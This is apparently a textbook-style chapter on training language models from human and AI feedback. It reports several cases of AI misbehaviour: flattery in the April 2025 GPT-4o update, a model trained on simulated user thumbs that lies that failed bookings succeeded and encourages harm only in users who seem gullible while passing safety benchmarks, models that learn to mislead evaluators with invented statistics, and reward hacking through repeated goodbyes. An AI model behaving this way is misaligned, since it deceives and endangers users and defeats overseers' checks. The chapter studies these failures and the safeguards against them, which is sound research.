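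A larger sample makes the measurement more precise, but it can't show whether extra hearts are good. OpenAI learned this from an update that did well in its A/B tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

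The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, changes to memory, fresher data and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

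For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.08. The honest answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.04. A developer who tests each change separately won't see the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up.

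Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the same decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. Four employees told them that users who tried this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it continued conversations and praised the user too readily, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gave performance metrics priority over these objections. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams later traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

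This puts more of the blame on user feedback than OpenAI's public explanation does. Both accounts could be true, since a heavy weight on thumbs would itself weaken the primary signal. But OpenAI has not published results from a version without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the version the company restored was also too flattering, which suggests that the problem began before this update. Thumbs may have played a part then too, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes them as one of the signals the company uses to shape its models.

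OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

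### What OpenAI has done since

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These improvements are large, but they may be overstated if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing.

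OpenAI still learns from users. The same document describes GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Training the router this way gives users' approval less direct influence over what a response says, though choosing the wrong model can still waste time or produce a worse answer.

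OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its model's responses in conversations about mental distress, and reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025).

The commercial pressure remained, and some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and shared a link to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

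### Does human feedback make models sycophantic?

How strongly people favour agreeable responses depends on whom the developer asks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far responses in three sets of preference comparisons agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points for Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 for users of Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three sets.

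Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The groups differed more when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Among Arena voters, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the user's claim was low-stakes to 16.3 when it was high-stakes, but among the crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

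This matters for thumbs feedback because, of the three groups, Arena voters are the most like ordinary users. They judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. The three datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the judge's role may explain only part of the gap. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that evidence about paid labellers applies to users.

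Sycophancy also has sources other than preference tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned from demonstrations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models had not trained on a product's thumbs, so the study doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause. But a developer who removes thumbs from training may still have a sycophantic model.

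*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proving that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among those the reward scores highly. A developer can check for this before training by sampling many responses to prompts that contain a false claim and counting how many of the highest-scoring responses agree with the claim.

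### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Flattery that everyone receives is fairly easy to notice, and ChatGPT's users complained about it within days. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown that a model can learn to behave badly towards only a few users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model at the time, using KTO on thumbs feedback from users simulated by other language models.

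In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to disapprove if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users in therapy-like conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of responses that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

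The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the text for everyone else suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to the rest. The same thing happened when the text didn't describe the users as gullible.

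Such a small group matters because a model can gain approval by treating its members differently from everyone else. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 50 points among the 2% and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. A model that encourages everybody loses 8.8 points overall, so training discourages this. A model that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the 2% gains one point overall, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

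Standard safety tests didn't detect the change. When 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no different from before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but otherwise didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini labelled harmful worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and started steering people away from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

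The study shows that training can produce this behaviour when the incentive exists, but not how often real users provide that incentive. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and admit that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They also point out that paid labellers are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response.

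Later work supports parts of the argument. In the Claude data in the previous section, real users often approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions. Kongsilp's simulated airline customers thanked an agent for work it had done wrongly, much like the users whose bookings had failed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, so the models adjusted their answers to a description of the user without further training on that user's thumbs.

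However, the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favour disempowering answers, so a reward based on broader judgments does not have to encourage them. The GPT-4o update confirmed that feedback from real users can contribute to sycophancy at scale, but did not show that the model singled out vulnerable people. None of this later evidence shows a model trained on real users' clicks learning which users to exploit.

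### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Giving reactions a low weight is the simplest safeguard, and Meta's experiment supports it. The version with a weight of 0.1 lost much less helpfulness than the version with 0.3, and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from it, but it still used the word "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. A low weight reduces reward hacking but does not limit it, because enough extra hearts can still outweigh a loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response scores well on helpfulness, which would stop a cheerful farewell from making up for an unhelpful answer. They have not tested this.

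A separate safety reward is necessary because users tend to penalise refusals. It mostly worked in Meta's experiment, where unsafe responses rose by only about 1.4 percentage points and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase them further. But that was still a relative rise of 12%, so the developer should check the safety results and increase the safety weight if necessary. The safety prompts also need to resemble the conversations in which users reward harm. Williams and colleagues used general safety data, which may be one reason the data had so little effect on the therapy conversations.

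Delayed outcomes, if well chosen, could correct for people who like a response now and regret it later. Many companies already track whether users come back, but the GPT-4o update would have scored well on that measure, since users in the A/B test returned more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but frequent use is clearly not proof of benefit. The follow-up questions and records of cancellations described in the previous section would be better measures, though there is little evidence for training on them. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a response than heart reactions are.

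A developer can use sycophancy tests to stop a bad model, whatever caused the problem, if someone has the authority to act on the results. A good test must distinguish flattery from warranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by first recording whether the user's claim is valid, and their automatic grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 responses. The test should also include users who seem vulnerable. A developer can send the same question twice, changing only the description of the user, and block the release if the vulnerable user gets worse advice. General benchmarks would probably miss this problem, as they did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

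Predicted reactions should never be the only condition for release. Han and colleagues propose using their heart predictor to block models that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety. On its own, this rule would probably have allowed the April update and might have blocked GPT-5 for being less flattering.

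## How far more human labels can improve a model

Paid labels avoid some of the problems with users' clicks, but four limits can keep a model from improving as a developer buys more labels. Extra labels help much more with some of these limits than with others.

| Limit | What more labels of the same kind do | What else the developer can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the labels | Average them out | More accurate labellers |
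| A reward model that only approximates people's preferences | Improve it, but more and more slowly | Separate evaluations that show when to stop training |
| Labels that describe an older model's responses | Very little | Labels on the current model's responses |
| Faults that labellers can't see | Make the wrong verdict more certain | More time, specialists, automatic tests |

### Random errors

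Suppose labellers pick the wrong response at random in a share e of comparisons. If careful judges would choose response A with probability p, the labellers choose A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. The distance from an even split is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the random variation hardly changes. Halving a signal quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)².

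| Labeller's accuracy | Labels needed for each error-free label | Cost of matching 100,000 error-free labels, at $2 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $200,000 |
| 84% | 2.2 | $430,000 |
| 70% | 6.3 | $1.25 million |
| 60% | 25 | $5 million |

By this rule, a label from someone who is right 84% of the time is worth about 2.9 times as much as one from someone who is right 70% of the time. A specialist who charges four times as much as the less accurate labeller has to be right 90% of the time to offer the same value for money.

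The rule is also a reason not to buy three labels for every training pair. If labellers are right 70% of the time, three labels carry about 1.5 times as much information when they are spread over three pairs as when they are combined into a majority vote on one pair. The developer still needs several labels on some pairs to measure agreement between labellers and to evaluate finished models.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that labellers share, and neither does majority voting. If careful readers would choose response A 60% of the time, but hurried labellers choose it only 45% of the time because response B sounds more confident, more labels from hurried labellers only make the estimate of that 45% more precise.

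### Training on labels that contain errors

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed some of the labels in existing datasets to measure the damage from wrong labels. The table gives their results on Anthropic's comparisons. Each figure is the share of contests won against the same model before preference tuning, with GPT-5 as the judge. In the reward model rows, the reward model chose the best of 20 responses.

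| Model and method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward model | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, standard reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, corrected reward model | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
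| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

By the formula above, reversing 40% of the labels is like throwing away 24 out of every 25. The larger model's standard reward model lost only about ten points, so most of those labels had been adding little. The smaller model's reward model did much worse, at 43.9%, and its choices were worse than the model's default response.

The correction assumes that each label has a fixed chance of being wrong and includes that chance in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model scores A three points above B but the label marks B as better, that label has 95% of the maximum influence in standard training. Assuming a 20% error rate reduces this to 12%. Unlike the method from Huang and colleagues, the correction works with a single label per pair.

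However, a correct label that exposes a confident mistake also loses most of its influence. The method also assumes that one response in each pair is better, so it treats reasonable disagreement as error. It works only if, for every kind of prompt, fewer than half the labels are wrong, so it cannot correct biases that most labellers share.

Another approach is to find the bad labels and remove them. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, trained a model with a method that nearly ignores very unlikely labels, then used the model to flag suspect ones. They estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset were wrong, which fits the accuracy of about 75% implied by the agreement rate reported earlier. Removing the suspect labels improved every training method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the filtered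 data beat their method on the unfiltered data.

The 25% estimate is uncertain. In a test where the researchers reversed 40% of the labels, the method's estimates ranged from 24% to 44% depending on one setting, and the default gave the lowest. Many of the flagged labels also weren't careless mistakes. Often the model should have refused the request, but both responses gave the information anyway, and labellers ranked them inconsistently. A "both bad" option would have prevented some of these errors more cheaply than a filter.

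### Why the true score rises and then falls

Even with error-free labels, a reward model is only an approximation, and training a language model against it for too long makes the responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against those, and tracked the large model's scores for the responses.

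They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over responses the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

true score = d(α − βd), when the reward model picks the best of n responses

true score = d(α − β log d), when reinforcement learning trains the language model

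Here α sets how steeply the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and its data.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score is 0.90 with 10 candidates and 1.18 with 100. It peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, although the reward model's score for the chosen response keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

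Random error in the reward model explains why the gains are smaller than they look, but not why they reverse. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and picking the highest-scoring response selects for both. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance in true quality, about 80% of each extra point is real, so true quality still rises.

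The fall probably happens because training produces responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer responses in the labelled data were usually better because they contained more useful detail, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Training then produces responses far longer than any a labeller saw, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to failures of this kind, and β decreased steadily as they made the reward model larger.

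A larger language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score, but both peaked at about the same distance from their starting points. Penalising movement away from the starting model, the usual safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn that their formulas could fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and today's models are far more capable than any they tested.

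*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

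In these experiments, the labels were correct by definition. With real labellers, the peak can be even lower because their labels can differ from what people want.

### What each extra comparison adds

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the true score and delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. They found no simple formula for how the number of labels affects the results.

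In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

In a simplified case where response quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. M pairwise comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the labels give no direct information about any others, so even a perfect method can do no better than pick the best of those 2M.

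To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the labeller and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best score achieved, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. The curve had a similar shape when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

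Under this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 84% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At the $6 per comparison worked out earlier, the extra 270,000 comparisons cost $1.62 million, while the extra 9,000 cost $54,000. Such slow gains from added data would also explain why reversing 40% of the labels did so little damage to the larger model's reward model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Reversing that many labels divides the useful data by 25, which undoes only about 1.4 tenfold increases.

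The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. Raising K more slowly wastes some of the information in the labels, while raising it faster leads the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

The experiment's exact numbers are doubtful for real projects. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and part of the measured gain must come from covering more subjects. A developer who labels one pair per prompt would have much broader coverage from the start and might see a different curve. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, and none of the labels came from people. The general pattern of steeply diminishing returns is more reliable than the exact formula.

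### Labels that describe an older model

Labellers compare pairs of responses from models that exist at the time. Once training changes how the model writes, the reward model must extrapolate to responses that no labeller has judged. This may have contributed to the repeated goodbyes in Meta's experiment if the earlier chatbot rarely said goodbye mid-conversation, because users would then have had few chances to withhold a heart from such responses.

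Collecting labels in rounds, and retraining the reward model each time on the current model's responses, reduces the damage from unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that covering a total training distance d in k equal rounds raises the true score by an extra βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Fresh labels do not reduce the loss from random error in the reward model, which is part of α.

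This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which probably requires a full batch of labels each time. Four rounds should therefore be compared with one batch four times as large. But the larger batch would contain only the old model's responses, so a developer with a fixed budget should probably save some of the money for later rounds.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more use out of existing labels. The method uses a preference model to estimate how often people would prefer the new model's responses, then corrects the estimate for the errors the preference model makes on the existing labels. It gives more weight to labels on responses that the new model is more likely to write than the old one.

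With enough data, the estimate is right if either the preference model or the old model's response probabilities are right. It can therefore still be right when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, as it is for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But if the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the old one to write some response, a single label on that response is weighted 1,000 times, and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers cap these weights to keep training stable. Weighting also cannot help with responses the old model never wrote.

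### When wrong answers look right

The last limit is what labellers can recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference tuning makes errors harder to spot. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each, small for the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Hired evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and received bonuses for correct judgements.

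| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before tuning | Wrong answers approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning barely made the models' answers more correct, but it made the models better at defending wrong ones, for instance by inventing statistics or keeping a false argument consistent. The tuned model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untuned model's program passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they were not making less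 effort.

The conditions favoured this outcome. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could check an answer properly in three minutes. The programming reward counted only the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The experiment is good evidence that tuning on hurried judgments can teach a model to pass hurried inspection, but it doesn't show that careful readers would have been fooled. However, the second reading reward was based on judgments from people with no time limit, and the model tuned with it misled the evaluators just as much.

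### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

On some hard problems, the model is now more reliable than the people who wrote the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. It first appeared to have missed several more, but the researchers went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. The corrected answer matched the model's in every one of these cases.

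Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. The audit attributed 86 of the model's 98 failed answers to errors in the test, 4 to errors in grading and only 8 to the model itself. It also found errors in 30 of 50 questions from a test on condensed matter physics.

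Human labels become less useful as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a labeller choosing between two answers is right 84% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the model. If the model is right 60% of the time, the labeller is right in 78% of their disagreements, so training on the labels corrects far more errors than it creates. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same labeller is right in only 22% of their disagreements, and training on the labels creates more errors than it corrects.

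### What raises the limit

Tasks that a computer can check avoid much of the problem. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which was based on the correct answer to the question or the full set of program tests. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The weakness was therefore in the reward, not in reinforcement learning.

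Giving people more time also helps. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could do the task when they weren't rushed. But four people who each spend 15 minutes use an hour of labour, 20 times as much as one three-minute judgment.

AI can help people decide where to spend that time. In the physics study, the experts rechecked solutions that disagreed with the model's answers. Otherwise, they might have had to rework all 50 problems to find the same mistakes. But this approach misses any error that the expert and the model both make. It also depended on numerical answers, which make disagreements obvious. When two essays or pieces of medical advice differ, someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

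Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had seldom tested AI assistance against errors that look convincing. Wen's team tested one automatic detector, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of faulty code. An earlier version had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the version Wen's team tested did little better than guessing on their tuned model.

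People's judgments remain valuable for questions about what people want or find worthwhile. Chandra and colleagues observed that AI agents asked to invent new physics problems tend to dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. A physicist who would need a day to check a calculation can probably see within minutes that a problem isn't worth solving, so labels for whether problems are worth solving could still help train even a very capable model.

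## Dividing the work between people and AI judges

Developers can't pay people to judge everything a model writes, and human labels correct fewer mistakes as the model improves. Developers therefore have AI do much of the judging and use people where their labels help most. They divide the work in four main ways, often combining several on one project.

| What people do | What the AI does | Main risk |
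|---|---|---|
| Write principles or a rubric | Judges every response against them | The rules omit something, or the AI misapplies them |
| Label a small set | Labels or filters a much larger set, using the small one as a guide | Errors in the small set spread to the large one |
| Label the items that a router sends them | Labels the rest | The AI is confidently wrong about an item it keeps |
| Label a random sample of the judge's decisions | Judges everything | People and the judge make the same mistake |

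### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a model to avoid harm without any human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote roughly ten principles and started with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking. They trained the model on many such rewrites.

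Next, the model wrote pairs of responses to harmful requests, and an AI judge chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI comparisons together with human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers preferred the new model to Anthropic's earlier models, which had learned from human labels for harm. Those labels had rewarded evasive answers, so the earlier models often refused to discuss anything controversial. But in the comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The new model's advantage therefore came partly from a better instruction, which Anthropic could also have given to the original labellers.

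Written principles are easier to inspect and change than tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and warn that automating supervision may make decisions harder to see.

### What an AI label costs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tuned one copy of a small model on comparisons labelled by people and another on comparisons labelled by a larger model, then asked people to judge the results.

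| | Tuned on human labels | Tuned on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The reward model fitted to AI labels predicted people's choices between summaries less accurately than the one fitted to human labels (74.2% against 79.3%). People liked the final summaries equally well, so labels can be useful for training even if they match human labels less well. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement, which suggests that a developer gains little by simply pooling the two.

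In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label on Google's price list. The AI price covers two runs with the responses in opposite orders, because AI judges tend to favour one position. Neither figure includes setting up the system or training the labellers. *JudgeLM*, published the same year, reported a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or $0.04 each.

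Prices per word have fallen since, but judges may now write much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes $8 per million input tokens (word pieces) and $40 per million output tokens for Anthropic's strongest public model. At Lee and colleagues' token counts, a label would cost about two cents. If the judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each run, it would cost 17 cents. The human label in the earlier budget cost $2, which is 12 to 110 times as much.

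The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes AI feedback as a default method, and these prices help explain why. The book adds that researchers have not fully established where AI feedback outperforms human data.

### From a human-checked seed to 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI used human labels to clean up 40 million existing preference pairs. They gathered the pairs from public datasets, where AI models had written nearly all the prompts or responses and many of the labels were unreliable.

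1. Describe the pairs. Language models recorded each pair's subject, whether it had an objective answer and how controversial it was. They also wrote a short guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Check a seed. The team began with 80,000 pairs. People verified some of them to make a "gold" set, and language models labelled others to make a "silver" set. The people could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.
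3. Find the weak spots. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They also retrieved a few for pairs it got right with low confidence.
4. Label the new pairs. Several language models voted on each one after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled.
5. Repeat. Eight rounds of steps 3 and 4 produced about a million pairs.
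6. Extend automatically. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept a public pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model so far or the language models. People took no part in this step, which brought the total to 26 million.

Each human label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $80,000. People therefore labelled fewer than one pair for every 200 in the final set. A developer paying US wages should expect to pay more, because $0.70 for five minutes is $8.40 an hour, and some of the paper's authors worked as unpaid annotators.

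The team tested the method on an early version of the data by training reward models on differently treated versions of the same pairs. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Treatment of the added pairs | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and labels judged wrong reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

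Training on 12 million more uncurated pairs didn't produce a better reward model than training on the seed. By contrast, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

How much human annotators improved the score depended on the information and tools they had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions and guidelines from step 1, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. A developer who pays for human labels but gives annotators no way to check facts may therefore get little for the money.

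The automatic step was also fairly reliable. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Two ready-made reward models used as the filter scored only 71% and 60%.

These results are good evidence that human guidance helps, but they don't show how much of it a developer needs today. The AI-only version never went through the final step, and many of the judges were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. Most benchmark answers also came from automatic methods. On a separate set labelled by people, though, the best reward model tested matched 81.2% of the labels, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

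For planning, Liu and colleagues suggest assuming $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for running a pair through the automatic filter. At those prices, 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and filtering for 1.5 million pairs would together cost $50,000.

### Sending people the right items

A router decides whether to pay for a human label for each item. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) described a router based on a model that predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels. The mix the router chose worked better than either kind of label alone.

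An AI judge may be uncertain which of two responses people prefer because people disagree, or because it predicts their preferences poorly. Sending people every uncertain comparison would therefore waste some labels. Suppose the judge gives each response an equal chance of being preferred. If people are evenly split, that estimate is correct and another label adds nothing, but if 95% of people would choose the same response, a few labels would correct the estimate.

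In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tried to separate two kinds of uncertainty in an AI judge's predictions. The method treats each prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels, estimates that number from labels already collected, and adds the number of human labels the item already has. People first label the items with the lowest totals.

The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence followed from the other. With a budget for a tenth of the items, ranking them by the judge's uncertainty from lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than ranking them by its total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels so far is much simpler and did about as well as the better ranking. The items were about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so that ranking depended mostly on label counts. Developers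 should probably start with the simpler rule.

An AI judge's stated confidence can be a misleading guide to which items people should check. In a second experiment, Lail had a recent OpenAI model predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description almost revealed the answer. Sending people the low-confidence items worked no better than choosing items at random.

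Other work is more favourable to using a model's confidence to divide the work. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of software engineering tasks in which models replaced 9–33% of human annotation without significantly changing agreement, provided that their confidence decided which items they handled. The dice task is artificial, and there are better ways to measure confidence than asking the model for a number. A developer should use items that are already labelled to check that low confidence goes with more errors.

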